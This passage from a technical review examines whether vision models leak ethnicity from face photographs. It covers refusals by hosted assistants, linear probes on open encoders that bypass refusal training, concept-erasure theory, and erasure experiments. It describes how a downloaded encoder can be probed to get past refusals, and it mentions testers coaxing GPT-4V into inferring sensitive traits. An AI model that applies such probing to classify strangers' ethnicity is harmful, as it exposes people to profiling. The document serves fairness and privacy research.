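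Refusals also vary with the request and the images, and sometimes between identical attempts. *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) asked GPT and Gemini models to alter photographs of people to show a different identity, and repeated each request five times under identical conditions. Gemini refused much less often than GPT and was more consistent across repeats. The refusal rate depended on the set of photographs and, for GPT, on the requested identity. A single trial per image would miss some of this variation.

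In *Who Gets Counted?*, every change of wording that lowered the refusal rate also lowered accuracy on the names the models did label. This is probably because the models had been declining the hardest names, so the extra labels were mostly poor guesses. The result suggests that low coverage and high accuracy often go together, but the study used names, and faces may behave differently.

Developers publish some information about this in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* lists "ungrounded inferences" among the risks that outside testers examined. *论文专题讲解* (2025), a Chinese-language guide to the card, explains that inferring race from a voice falls under this heading and that the model should refuse to do it. Nationality and accent fall under a different heading, and the model should answer questions about them cautiously. The two headings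 are hard to keep separate, because in many countries a guess at nationality is also a guess at ethnicity.

Galileo's *GPT-4V Safety Study Uncovers Visual Jailbreaks and Privacy Dangers*, a software vendor's account of OpenAI's testing, reports that testers could get GPT-4V to guess sensitive traits from facial features, clothing logos and landmarks. OpenAI trained the model to refuse requests to identify people. The bias section of OpenAI's more recent *GPT-5.6* card contains only one test, of first-person fairness, which measures whether the model treats its own users differently according to who they seem to be. It does not measure whether the model will classify strangers in a photograph.

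### Hosted assistants and downloadable weights

Refusal training changes what the language model writes, but the embeddings that the image encoder produces from a photograph can still contain information about ethnicity. Whether anyone can access that information depends on how the developer provides the model.

With a hosted assistant, the company runs the model on its own computers and the user receives only text. The company can decline requests, detect and close accounts that upload thousands of faces, and change the model's behaviour quickly. If it also sells access to the embeddings, much of this protection is lost, because a customer can train a probe on them without prompting the assistant.

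Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run its image encoder alone and probe the embeddings, which bypasses the part of the model that refuses. Qwen2-VL's frequent refusals may discourage a casual user, but they don't protect against someone who probes its encoder. Many open vision-language models also reuse an encoder that is already public. LLaVA-1.5 uses a version of CLIP, so withholding LLaVA-1.5 would not have kept its encoder from anyone.

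The table compares the routes.

| Route | Published accuracy on FairFace | Labelled faces for training | Skill needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Category names with CLIP | 58.3% White, 91.3% all others | None | A short script |
| Question to a downloadable model | Up to 69%, seven groups | None | Running a published model |
| Question to a hosted assistant | No comparable figure, and some refuse | None | Typing |
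| Linear probe on CLIP | 71% to 74%, seven groups | About 85,000 in that test, though fewer can work | A short training script |

The gap between 69% and 74% is small, and the probe and the question-answering models were scored on different selections of FairFace photographs. Prompting also depends on labels more than the table suggests, because finding out which wording works, or whether any does, requires checking the answers against labelled faces. OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that they had repeatedly consulted large labelled test sets while developing CLIP, which someone with no labels could not do.

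Prompting also depends on the captions in a model's training data, which limits it for the uses documented in China. It works best for groups that are often named in captions and recognisable in the accompanying images, and there may be few useful captions for a narrow distinction such as Uyghur versus Han. A probe learns the distinction from photographs that its maker supplies, so it can work even if the model has never connected a word to the group.

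## What attribute removal can guarantee in theory

Refusals don't stop a probe, so a developer who wants to stop one has to change the embeddings. Concept erasure changes embeddings, or the weights that produce them, so that nobody can predict a chosen attribute from them. Replacing every embedding with zeros would do this for ethnicity but would also make the embeddings useless, so the practical aim is to remove one attribute and disturb the other information as little as possible.

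Several erasure methods come with proofs. The proofs are sound, but they rule out fewer attacks than the word "erasure" suggests.

### Linear guardedness

The best-understood guarantee covers only linear classifiers. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) called a set of embeddings linearly guarded if no linear classifier was more accurate than always guessing the largest group. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) defined the guarantee by average loss instead of accuracy, which made exact theorems possible.

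Let $X$ be the embedding of a random face and $Z$ its group label. A linear predictor turns $X$ into scores $b + AX$, where $A$ is a table of weights and $b$ a list of constants. A loss $\mathcal{L}$ is a penalty for scores that fit the label badly. It is convex if the penalty for an average of several predictions never exceeds the average of their penalties, which is true of the logistic loss used to train ordinary probes. $X$ linearly guards $Z$ if, for every convex loss,

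$$\inf_{A,\,b}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(b + AX,\, Z)\big] \;=\; \inf_{b}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(b,\, Z)\big]$$

The left side is the lowest average penalty any linear predictor can achieve, and the right side is the lowest a constant guess can achieve. If they are equal, the embedding does not help a linear predictor.

Belrose and colleagues proved that this holds exactly when every group has the same mean embedding:

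$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid Z = j] = \mathbb{E}[X] \quad \text{for every group } j$$

An equivalent condition is that the cross-covariance matrix $\Sigma_{XZ}$, which measures how each number in the embedding varies with membership of each group, is zero. Its entry for number $i$ and group $j$ is $P(Z=j)\,(\mathbb{E}[X_i \mid Z=j] - \mathbb{E}[X_i])$, which is zero only if the group's mean matches the overall mean.

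Replacing every face embedding in a group with the group's mean cannot raise a linear predictor's average loss, because the loss is convex. If all the groups share one mean, the predictor then receives the same input for every face, so a constant guess does at least as well. Conversely, if one group's mean differs, starting from the best constant guess and tilting the weights slightly towards that difference lowers the logistic loss, so the embeddings were not guarded.

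A developer can achieve linear guardedness on a dataset by giving every group the same average representation. The groups may still differ in any other respect, such as spread or shape.

### The LEACE formula

LEACE stands for least-squares concept erasure. It makes the averages equal with the smallest possible change to the embeddings, measured by mean squared distance:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\, (x - \mathbb{E}[X])$$

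Here $x$ is one face's embedding and $\mathbb{E}[X]$ is the average embedding over all faces. The whitening matrix $W = (\Sigma_{XX}^{1/2})^{+}$ rescales the embeddings so that they vary equally in every direction, and $W^{+}$ undoes this. $\Sigma_{XX}$ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings, and the superscript $+$ marks a pseudoinverse. $P$ is the projection onto the span of the columns of $W\Sigma_{XZ}$, which contains the directions in which the groups' whitened averages differ. From right to left, the formula centres the embedding, whitens it, keeps only the part along the group differences, undoes the whitening and subtracts the result from the original.

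$\Sigma_{XZ}$ has one column per group. Every face belongs to exactly one group, so the columns add up to zero and the others determine the last one. With FairFace's seven groups, LEACE therefore removes at most six dimensions, leaving at least 762 dimensions of a 768-dimensional embedding.

Earlier methods deleted more dimensions than LEACE. Ravfogel and colleagues' iterative nullspace projection trains a linear classifier, deletes the directions it uses, and repeats this on what is left until no linear classifier works. When Belrose and colleagues used it to remove information about 18 parts of speech from a language model's embeddings, 20 rounds deleted 360 dimensions and a linear classifier could still beat the majority guess. LEACE prevented this by deleting 17 dimensions.

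*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022) sets up a game that trains a linear predictor to recover the label while adjusting a projection to prevent it. *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2022) introduced spectral removal, which deletes the directions that covary most with the label. For two groups, *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) projects out the difference between their averages, which protected about as well against linear classifiers as 35 rounds of the iterative method.

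Belrose and colleagues' theorem implies that the last two methods also guarantee linear guardedness if they delete every direction in which the averages differ. Fair PCA also guarantees it with suitable settings, which explains why Ali and colleagues' race probe on CLIP dropped to 19%, the score for always answering "White".

### Two groups that differ only in their averages

An appendix to the LEACE paper has an example small enough to check by hand. Each embedding has two numbers, and each group has two equally common faces.

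| Group | Before erasure | After LEACE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | (1, 2) and (−1, 0) | (1, 1) and (−1, −1) |
| B | (1, 0) and (−1, −2) | (1, 1) and (−1, −1) |

Before erasure, a linear rule identifies the group perfectly, because the second number is larger than the first in group A and smaller in group B. The group averages are (0, 1) for A and (0, −1) for B.

With two groups, the formula simplifies. Write the label as +1 for A and −1 for B, and let $s$ be its covariance with the embedding. Since the overall average is zero here,

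$$r(x) = x - s\,\frac{s^\top \Sigma_{XX}^{-1} x}{s^\top \Sigma_{XX}^{-1} s}, \qquad s = \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma_{XX} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 1 & 2\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying out gives $s^\top \Sigma_{XX}^{-1} = (-1, 1)$, so the denominator is 1 and the numerator is $x_2 - x_1$. LEACE therefore subtracts $x_2 - x_1$ from the second number. That difference is +1 for every face in A and −1 for every face in B, so here LEACE subtracts exactly the label.

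Setting the second number to zero would also remove the information about the group, but it would move the points by a mean squared distance of 2, compared with 1 for LEACE. LEACE moves them less because it uses the first number, which partly predicts the second but carries no information about the group.

After erasure the groups coincide, so no classifier of any kind can separate them. This happens whenever one group is a shifted copy of the other, because an eraser that cancels the shift moves each face in one group to the same point as its counterpart in the other. Real groups of faces are very unlikely to be shifted copies of each other.

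### A label that depends on a product

Now suppose group A has the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and group B has (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so the embeddings are already linearly guarded. $\Sigma_{XZ}$ is zero, so $P$ is zero and LEACE returns every point unchanged. Logistic regression predicts a 50% probability for every face, yet the product of the two numbers identifies the group every time, since it is positive for A and negative for B. A pattern like this might explain why a linear probe missed race in some chest X-ray embeddings when a small neural network found it.

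Even a linear rule can do better than chance here. Assigning a point to A whenever $x_1 + x_2$ exceeds 1 gets three of the four points right, or 75%. Logistic regression doesn't find this rule because any nonzero weights increase the penalty on the points they get wrong by more than they reduce it on the others. The LEACE guarantee concerns the average penalty, so it allows this rule. Under Ravfogel and colleagues' accuracy-based definition, these four points are not guarded.

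He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that a linear score can still help rank people by group even when the group averages are equal. They also note that a logistic probe trained and tested on the data used to fit LEACE gets an AUROC of exactly 0.5 by construction, so that result is no evidence about new faces. On new data the averages will differ a little. When the original group difference is strong, the squared size of the leftover difference grows with the number of dimensions and shrinks in proportion to the number of examples used to fit the eraser. Using FairFace's 86,744 training images instead of 500 would make the squared difference about 170 times smaller.

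Real embeddings do retain nonlinear traces of an attribute after linear removal. In Ravfogel and colleagues' test on word embeddings, 35 rounds of projection lowered a linear classifier's accuracy on gender from 100% to 49.3%, but a network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) describes another leak, in which the predictions of an ordinary multiclass classifier trained on guarded embeddings can reveal the attribute that the embeddings were supposed to hide.

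### Nonlinear guardedness and its cost

Erasure stops every classifier from predicting the label only if the erased embedding $X'$ is statistically independent of the label. This condition, called nonlinear guardedness, requires the whole distribution of $X'$ to match between groups, not just its average.

Some loss of other information is unavoidable. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a ceiling on what can survive:

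$$I(X'; X) \le H(X \mid Z)$$

The left side is the information, in bits, that the erased embedding keeps about the original. The right side is the uncertainty about the original embedding that remains once the group is known. In the product example, the four equally likely points carry 2 bits and the group accounts for 1, so the erased embedding can keep at most 1 bit. Deleting the second number achieves this maximum, because each group then consists of one 1 and one −1.

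For seven groups the label contains at most $\log_2 7 \approx 2.81$ bits, so by this bound the unavoidable loss per face is tiny. In practice the bound is hard to reach. The paper assumes a finite set of possible embeddings, no embedding shared between groups, and known distributions. Its method reaches the bound only when every group has the same set of probabilities, though these may be assigned to different embeddings. Even then, the method may pair faces from different groups arbitrarily, which may scramble the preserved information so much that nobody can use it for an ordinary task.

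Three recent methods aim for something more useful. They were all tested on text embeddings.

In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) look for a projection that makes the groups' distributions indistinguishable. They measure the remaining gap with the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between distributions that, with their kernel, is zero only if the distributions are identical. The user chooses how many dimensions to keep, and keeping fewer usually erases the group attribute more thoroughly but also removes more of the other information. In the product example, keeping one dimension works if it is one of the two original numbers. The sum $x_1 + x_2$ would be a bad choice because it is always 0 in group B and never 0 in group A. Since approximate matching can leave a small difference in averages, they also offer a version that applies LEACE first.

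Obliviator, described in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026), replaces the projection with trained networks and uses the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). Roughly, HSIC sums the squared strengths of the correlations between smooth functions of the embedding and functions of the label. In the product example, $x_1 x_2$ is one such function of the embedding. With suitable kernels, HSIC is zero only when the embedding and the label are fully independent.

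Earlier nonlinear erasers, such as the one in *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022), applied linear erasure after mapping the embeddings into a richer space. Akbari and colleagues explain that this protects only against classifiers that are linear in that same space. Obliviator instead alternates between two steps. It first trains a network to lower the embedding's HSIC with the attribute while keeping high its HSIC with the original embedding and any task labels. Then it re-expresses the result to make the useful information easier to preserve in the next round.

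In Akbari and colleagues' tests, the best earlier method left a nonlinear classifier 8 to 14 points above chance, while Obliviator brought it down to about chance. Embeddings from more capable language models generally lost less useful information during erasure, so part of the loss depends on how a particular model arranges what it has learned. Erasing dialect also did more damage to the prediction of mood when the researchers skewed the sample so that 80% of the "happy" tweets were in African-American English and 80% of the "sad" ones were in Standard American English.

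*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) presents the newest method, which also has the cleanest theory. The method trains an encoder to compress the embedding and a decoder to rebuild the original from the compressed version and the label. A penalty pushes the compressed version towards independence from the label. Since the decoder receives the label separately, the compressed version doesn't need to contain it. Simai and colleagues proved that if the reconstruction is perfect and the independence is complete, no other version of the embedding that is independent of the label keeps more information.

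In tests on short biographies, where the goal was to remove gender while keeping profession predictable, their method had about 74% accuracy on profession when gender predictions were close to chance. Obliviator had about 61% when it was given profession labels during erasure and 56% without them. As a rough comparison, Belrose and colleagues got 79.3% on the same kind of embeddings before any erasure and 77.3% after LEACE, which guards only against linear classifiers.

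The theorem assumes that the attribute is independent of everything else worth keeping. Simai and colleagues call this assumption idealised, although small departures from it did little damage in their simulation. They also say that training isn't guaranteed to reach perfect reconstruction or complete independence. A developer can check independence only on samples, with particular tests and probes, so failing to find ethnicity doesn't prove that it is gone. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that hiding an attribute from every nonlinear attacker without wrecking the embedding is intractable unless one knows in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, the embedding could contain the attribute in encrypted form, and erasing it would probably be as hard as breaking the encryption.

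### When the attribute correlates with the task

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, consider software that screens CVs by profession. Some professions are mostly male or mostly female, so deleting the directions that reveal gender also deletes some of what reveals profession. Their eraser, SPLICE, multiplies centred embeddings by a matrix $M$ that satisfies two conditions:

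$$M\,\Sigma_{XZ} = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad M\,\Sigma_{XY} = \Sigma_{XY}$$

where $Y$ is the task label. The first condition gives linear guardedness, and the second preserves the covariance between embedding and task. It works as long as the two sets of directions don't overlap.

Holstege and colleagues also proved that if two projections delete the same directions, a linear classifier retrained on either, without a penalty on its weights, makes identical predictions. SPLICE therefore improves on LEACE only when the classifier stays fixed or its training penalises large weights.

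He and colleagues showed that the underlying conflict can't be avoided. One of their datasets contains 19,237 chest X-rays. The task is to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute to erase is the presence of a chest tube, which indicates past treatment. A collapsed lung appears in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of the rest. Suppose a score averages 1 for collapsed lungs and 0 for the others, with or without a tube. The score then carries no information about the tube beyond the diagnosis, but it averages 0.88 for images with a tube and 0.11 for images without one. Linear guardedness requires these two averages to be equal. An eraser must therefore either remove the linear difference between collapsed and healthy lungs or leave the tube linearly detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

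Ravfogel and colleagues had noticed the same thing with biographies. Gender may be guarded across a whole dataset but still be predictable among the nurses in it.

Their remedy was to fit the classifiers within one profession at a time. Similarly, He and colleagues' version of LEACE makes the averages equal within each diagnosis and leaves in any information about the attribute that the diagnosis reveals. Both remedies require the developer to name the task in advance. A general vision model has no single task, so its developer can't say which correlations to keep.

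Complete independence doesn't solve this problem either. In the product example, deleting the second number leaves one that reveals nothing about the group, but anyone who learns the second number from another source can multiply the two and recover the group label. He and colleagues use an equivalent construction, in which the task label is the missing information. With photographs, the missing information might be a caption or the place where someone took the picture.

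### Why a guarantee on embeddings doesn't protect weights

All these guarantees apply to embeddings after erasure, so they can be useful to a company that runs the encoder on its own servers and sends customers only the erased embeddings. Publishing the weights is different, because anyone who downloads them can choose which calculations to run.

Ravfogel and colleagues build a fair classifier by leaving the trained encoder unchanged, applying the projection to its output, and retraining only the final layer. Anyone who downloads the classifier gets the original encoder and a separate projection matrix, and can skip the projection by deleting a line of code.

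A developer could multiply the erasing projection into the encoder's last weight matrix, so that there is no separate step to delete. The input to that matrix would still be intact. In CLIP, the last matrix projects into the space shared with text. Researchers usually attach linear probes to its input, and He and colleagues took their CLIP embeddings from there, so a standard probe would bypass the erasure. *FairSplit* has a similar limitation, because its encoder still computes the sensitive part of the embedding that the classifier ignores.

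Earlier layers are a further problem, since Krug and Stober found groups easiest to separate in the middle of a network. Linear guardedness at one layer doesn't carry over to the next. In the product example, a layer with two ordinary units can compute

$$\max(0,\, x_1 + x_2) + \max(0,\, -x_1 - x_2)$$

which is 2 for every point in group A and 0 for every point in group B. The input was linearly guarded, and after one layer a linear probe reads the label perfectly.

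Belrose and colleagues propose concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE at every layer. It fits an eraser at one layer, passes the erased values to the next layer and fits another there. Fitting all the erasers separately on the unmodified network could fail, because each edit changes what the later layers receive. Scrubbing can do a lot of harm to a network that relies on the attribute. Removing parts of speech from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA language model raised its prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. Removing ethnicity would probably harm a general vision model far less than removing parts of speech harms a language model. But the protection would still only work against linear classifiers, and a user could switch the erasers off.

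The guarantee no longer holds after fine-tuning, even if the user leaves every eraser in place. The erasers make the group averages equal for one set of weights and one population of faces, and fine-tuning changes the weights. A frozen projection that removes six directions from a 768-dimensional embedding leaves the other 762. If any earlier layer still carries the difference between groups, training on labelled faces can bring it back in the remaining dimensions.

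## Experiments that remove ethnicity from embeddings

Researchers test erasure in practice by freezing an encoder, removing the attribute from its embeddings, and training new probes on the edited embeddings. Like the guarantees above, the results apply only where users can't access the original embeddings.

Many published experiments measure whether a model's outputs have become fairer, rather than whether ethnicity can still be predicted from its embeddings. Image search may return a more even mix of people, for example, while ethnicity stays just as easy to predict.

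### Linear erasure on chest X-rays

*Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, published in November 2026, reports the most complete before-and-after test of race removal, using chest X-rays. The study sampled 15,000 patients from each of two public collections and computed embeddings with three frozen encoders: the general-purpose DINOv2; BiomedCLIP, trained on scientific images and their captions; and RAD-DINO, trained on radiology images. The erasure results cover only BiomedCLIP and RAD-DINO on CheXpert, the one collection with race labels.

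The researchers used LEACE, which equalises the groups' average embeddings, to remove sex, race and age band together. They then trained a linear probe and a small neural network on the altered embeddings. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over the categories of each attribute.

| Encoder | Attribute | Linear, before | Linear, after | Nonlinear, before | Nonlinear, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
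| BiomedCLIP | Race | 0.704 | 0.512 | 0.683 | 0.591 |
| BiomedCLIP | Sex | 0.893 | 0.564 | 0.914 | 0.794 |
| BiomedCLIP | Age | 0.746 | 0.442 | 0.820 | 0.561 |
| RAD-DINO | Race | 0.802 | 0.541 | 0.804 | 0.666 |
| RAD-DINO | Sex | 0.998 | 0.683 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| RAD-DINO | Age | 0.872 | 0.511 | 0.853 | 0.692 |

After erasure, the linear probe lost nearly all of its ability to predict race, while the neural network kept about half of its margin over chance on both encoders. On RAD-DINO, sex was still almost as easy to predict as before, but only with a nonlinear probe.

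The AUROC of 0.666 probably underestimates how much ethnicity information remains, because the network trained for only 20 passes over the embeddings of at most 12,000 patients. Kim's team got 0.91 after a linear removal, with far more X-rays and only two groups to separate.

The linear figures also depend on how the researchers fitted LEACE. They fitted it on individual X-rays, but the probes used one averaged embedding per patient. A patient with ten X-rays counted ten times in the fit and once in the probe, so group averages that match when computed over X-rays may not match when computed over patients. The researchers suggest this is one reason the linear probe could still predict sex on RAD-DINO.

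They also deliberately fitted LEACE on all 15,000 patients, including those they later tested on, because they were using erasure to study the models and not proposing it as a defence to deploy. A deployed eraser would be applied to new people, whose group averages would match those of the fitting data less well.

This overlap can even push a probe below chance. Suppose the group averages match exactly over the whole dataset, and a probe trains on four fifths of it. Any gap between the averages in the training part must be offset by a gap about four times as large, in the opposite direction, in the remaining fifth. The probe then learns a rule that is wrong for the patients it is tested on. This may explain BiomedCLIP's 0.442 for age. If so, its 0.512 for race is probably too low as well.

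Two other limits concern the data. RAD-DINO's training images included CheXpert, so the researchers treat its results as an upper bound for a domain-matched encoder. The race labels are also coarse, and Hispanic patients are counted in the other groups.

Erasure lowered the AUROC for disease detection by only about 0.02 on BiomedCLIP and 0.01 on RAD-DINO. On BiomedCLIP, the gap between Black and White patients in how often a classifier declared sick patients healthy shrank from 0.095 to 0.044, although the confidence interval for the change included zero. On RAD-DINO, the gap shrank only from 0.106 to 0.096, even though erasure reduced the linear probe's ability to detect race more on that model.

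### Race in face embeddings

For faces, the closest equivalent is Ali and colleagues' test of fair PCA on CLIP. After fair PCA, a linear probe predicted race no better than a constant guess. They did not test whether a neural network could still recover race.

The same study is more informative about how removing race affects accuracy on other tasks. It compared fair PCA with a cruder method that ranks the 512 numbers in the embedding by their mutual information with race (how much knowing each number reduces uncertainty about race) and deletes the top ones. The table gives CLIP ViT-B/16's accuracy on ordinary prompting tasks after each method had removed race.

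| Task | Original | Fair PCA | 112 numbers deleted | 256 numbers deleted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet categories | 63.8% | 63.5% | 58.3% | 43.4% |
| Dishes of food | 87.0% | 86.3% | 85.1% | 76.5% |
| Car models | 65.6% | 65.3% | 59.8% | 49.0% |

(On a fourth set, of everyday objects, the milder deletion happened to raise accuracy by about two points.)

Fair PCA lowered performance by less than one point on each task. Deleting numbers from the embedding did more damage because each number carries a mix of information, including what the model needs to recognise food or cars. Fair PCA instead removes a few directions that combine all the numbers, which avoids most of that damage.

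*FairSplit* (October 2026) used both linear and nonlinear probes, but its experiments on frozen CLIP tested gender, not race. A neural network still predicted gender from the part of the embedding meant to be free of it, with 89% to 97% balanced accuracy (chance is 50%).

*FairSplit* reports results for race only from a different experiment, on UTKFace. There the researchers trained the encoder, a ResNet-18, along with the classifier instead of freezing it. The classifier sorted faces into three age bands, and the race categories were White, Black and Other.

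| Measure | Ordinary training | *FairSplit* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probe for race (chance 33%) | 69.4% | 48.9% |
| Nonlinear probe for race (chance 33%) | 68.2% | 60.6% |
| Largest gap between racial groups in the age bands assigned | 27.9 points | 12.6 points |

The gap in outputs more than halved, while the nonlinear probe lost only about a fifth of its margin over chance. This is possible because the age classifier was linear and so could not use most of the remaining race information. When the researchers replaced its final layer with a nonlinear one, the gap was 17.5 points, larger than with the linear layer but still much smaller than the 30.4 points without *FairSplit*.

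A third experiment concerns deepfake detectors, software that identifies computer-generated or altered pictures of people. These detectors wrongly flag real faces as fake more often for some groups than for others. *FairReL* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the problem to fine-tuning on unbalanced data. Its detector starts from CLIP ViT-L/14 and splits the weights of the attention layers into a large frozen part and a very small trainable part. During training, one penalty reduces differences between groups in coarse and fine image detail. A second pulls the groups' average features together, separately for real and fake faces.

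Lu and colleagues then trained a linear probe to classify faces as Asian, Black or White from the trainable part's features alone. Balanced accuracy was 63.7% without the penalties, 54.9% with the first, 58.4% with the second and 50.9% with both. Random guessing would score 33.3%.

Lu and colleagues measured recoverable ethnicity only in a small part of the network. The frozen part alone gave 66.0%, which they expected because they write that it inevitably encodes skin tone and face shape. The finished detector runs both parts together, but anyone who downloads it can use the frozen part alone. Their method is reasonable for its purpose, which is to stop fine-tuning from adding new shortcuts, not to remove ethnicity information from CLIP.

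The probe scores are also surprisingly low. A linear probe on a smaller CLIP model gets 74% on FairFace with seven groups, so a score of 66.0% with only three groups suggests that the video frames were hard to classify or that the probe was trained too little. Either problem would make the remaining ethnicity signal look weaker than it is.

### Fairer search results from the same embeddings

An, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness*, used a sparse autoencoder to switch off race-related features inside CLIP. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an embedding as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Each number is called a feature and often corresponds to something a person can recognise.

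An and colleagues trained the autoencoder on FairFace photographs without the labels, then used the labels to find features that were active for most faces in one group and not in the others. They set the strongest such feature for each group to zero and converted the list of features back into an embedding.

To measure the effect, they had CLIP retrieve FairFace faces for neutral captions about jobs, activities and character traits, and checked how far the top 1,000 results were from an even mix. Max Skew, their score, uses the logarithm of the ratio between a group's share of the results and the share it would have in an even mix. For race, the score was 43.5 with the race features turned off and 57.6 with randomly chosen features turned off. This means the most over-represented group had very roughly 1.5 times its even share instead of 1.8 times.

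These figures come from replacing the embedding completely with the autoencoder's version, which badly degrades it. In a parallel test with gender features, this cut the image encoder's accuracy on ten easy object categories from 99.5% to 59.1%. An and colleagues therefore prefer a blend of 60% new embedding and 40% original, which kept accuracy at 97.5%. With that blend, the racial skew was 55.8, compared with 61.0 for random features, so most of the benefit disappeared.

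These measures all describe search results, so they do not show how well a probe could predict race from the altered embeddings. There is good reason to expect that a probe still could with the blended version. If the autoencoder removes a direction that separates two groups, adding back 40% of the original embedding restores that direction at 40% of its strength. The spread within each group along that direction shrinks by the same factor, so the groups overlap no more than before, and a linear probe can compensate with larger weights.

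An and colleagues also tried changing only CLIP's text encoder. For captions with adjectives, this lowered the gender skew in search results from 21.9 to 7.1, compared with 14.2 for the version that changes the image encoder. But the image embeddings did not change, so any probe trained on them, for gender or race, would score the same as before.

A search engine ranks photographs by a single number, their similarity to the caption, so evening out the results across ethnic groups only requires changing that number. Someone who trains a probe can combine all 512 numbers in the embedding in whatever way best reveals ethnicity. Fairness scores are therefore a poor substitute for probes when the concern is misuse.

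Removing ethnicity linearly from embeddings does not guarantee balanced search results. Ali and colleagues found that after fair PCA, the groups' average similarity to a caption no longer differed significantly for most captions, but the images retrieved were sometimes still skewed. They attribute this to the search selecting only a small subset of images. A difference in spread could have the same effect. For example, two groups could have normally distributed scores with the same average, but one group's scores could be spread 20% more widely. A search that returns only faces at least two of the narrower group's standard deviations above the average would then return about 2.3% of that group and 4.8% of the other.

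### Why identity is a different test

A developer might reasonably hope that an encoder that cannot recognise individuals cannot reveal their ethnicity either. *From Measurement to Mitigation* (George, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether CLIP, DINOv2, its successor DINOv3, and SSCD, an encoder for detecting copied images, can recognise individuals. The study comes from Persona, a company that sells identity verification. Persona has a commercial interest in the answer because many firms want to catch reused or altered documents without falling under the rules on biometric data.

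The team trained a verifier to judge whether two photographs showed the same person. They set its threshold so that it would wrongly match about 1 in 10,000 pairs of different people, then tested it on people who appeared in neither the training nor the threshold-setting data. By this measure, the embeddings from all four encoders revealed little about identity, though CLIP's revealed the most. Attempts to reconstruct a recognisable face from an embedding also failed.

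The biometric benchmark in which CLIP models matched most same-person pairs allowed a hundred times as many false matches as this test and used other photographs, so the two results need not conflict. Whether identity leakage counts as "low" depends on how many false matches the user will tolerate.

George and colleagues then reduced the leakage further with a projection. They average each person's embeddings, subtract the average over everyone, and find the directions along which these personal averages differ most. If $U_r$ holds the $r$ strongest of those directions, the cleaned embedding is

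$$\tilde z = (I - U_r U_r^\top)\, z$$

which they then rescale to length 1. In their illustration with CLIP, they removed 192 of 512 directions. They report that the projection brought linear identity matching close to chance, kept most of the embeddings' usefulness for tasks that don't involve identifying people, and worked on a second dataset with only slightly weaker results.

But recognising a person takes far more information than placing them in a group. Singling out 1 person in 10,000 takes about 13 bits, whereas choosing among seven groups takes less than 3. An embedding that recorded only which of seven equally common groups a person belongs to would classify ethnicity perfectly, but it would be nearly useless for matching faces because two strangers would belong to the same group one time in seven. To cut false matches to 1 in 10,000, the matcher would have to reject nearly all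 same-group pairs at random, and it would then recognise the right person only about 0.07% of the time. A test for identity leakage would therefore rate the embedding as very safe, even though it reveals each person's group.

Published probes show a similar but less extreme pattern in real encoders. CLIP embeddings reveal little about identity at Persona's strict threshold, yet linear probes on them can still classify faces by race. DINOv2 embeddings revealed less about identity than CLIP's, but in the X-ray study a linear probe on them predicted race with an AUROC of 0.76.

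That study found a similar result for another privacy risk, membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a patient's records were in a model's training data. A patient's exposure to this attack had almost no relation to how strongly the embedding revealed their race, and erasing sex, race and age left the attack as successful as before.

Persona's projection may nevertheless remove some ethnicity information as a side effect. A group's average embedding is the average of its members' personal averages, so any difference between group averages lies within the directions along which people differ. Deshpande's result with five numbers per face suggests that ethnicity may be among the strongest of those directions. If so, deleting 192 directions would remove much of the linear signal. But the projection targets only differences in averages, and the X-ray results show how much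 a nonlinear probe can find after a linear method has removed those. Measuring what remains would require training linear and nonlinear ethnicity probes on the projected embeddings.

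## Experiments on whether removal and blocking survive fine-tuning

The removal experiments described so far froze the encoder and edited its outputs. Someone who downloads a published model can also keep training it, so a safeguard needs to survive deliberate changes to the weights, a property called tamper resistance. Researchers test this by fine-tuning the protected model as a misuser would and measuring how much of the removed or blocked capability returns.

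Nobody appears to have blocked ethnicity in a general vision encoder such as CLIP or DINOv2, then fine-tuned that encoder on labelled faces and published the scores. The closest evidence comes from a small face network, a small text model and several image models in which researchers blocked the recognition of objects, digits or vehicles.

### A gender classifier turned into a race classifier

Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, trained a small network to classify gender in UTKFace photographs shrunk to 50 by 50 pixels. They then trained a second network to predict race from the first network's last layer before the output. It was right for 62.2% of test faces, compared with 42.5% for always guessing the largest group. Race and gender were almost uncorrelated in the data, so classifying gender did not require information about race.

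They also tried to remove race with adversarial training, in which one network learns to predict race from the embeddings while the other learns to prevent it. Race accuracy fell to 53.3%, and gender accuracy stayed near 90%. But a stronger attack they designed to undo this kind of removal raised race accuracy to 59.4%, restoring about 86% of the original margin over guessing. Strengthening the removal made race easier to predict. A second method, which limits the total information an embedding keeps, held race accuracy to 54.3% against the same attack but lowered gender accuracy by about two points.

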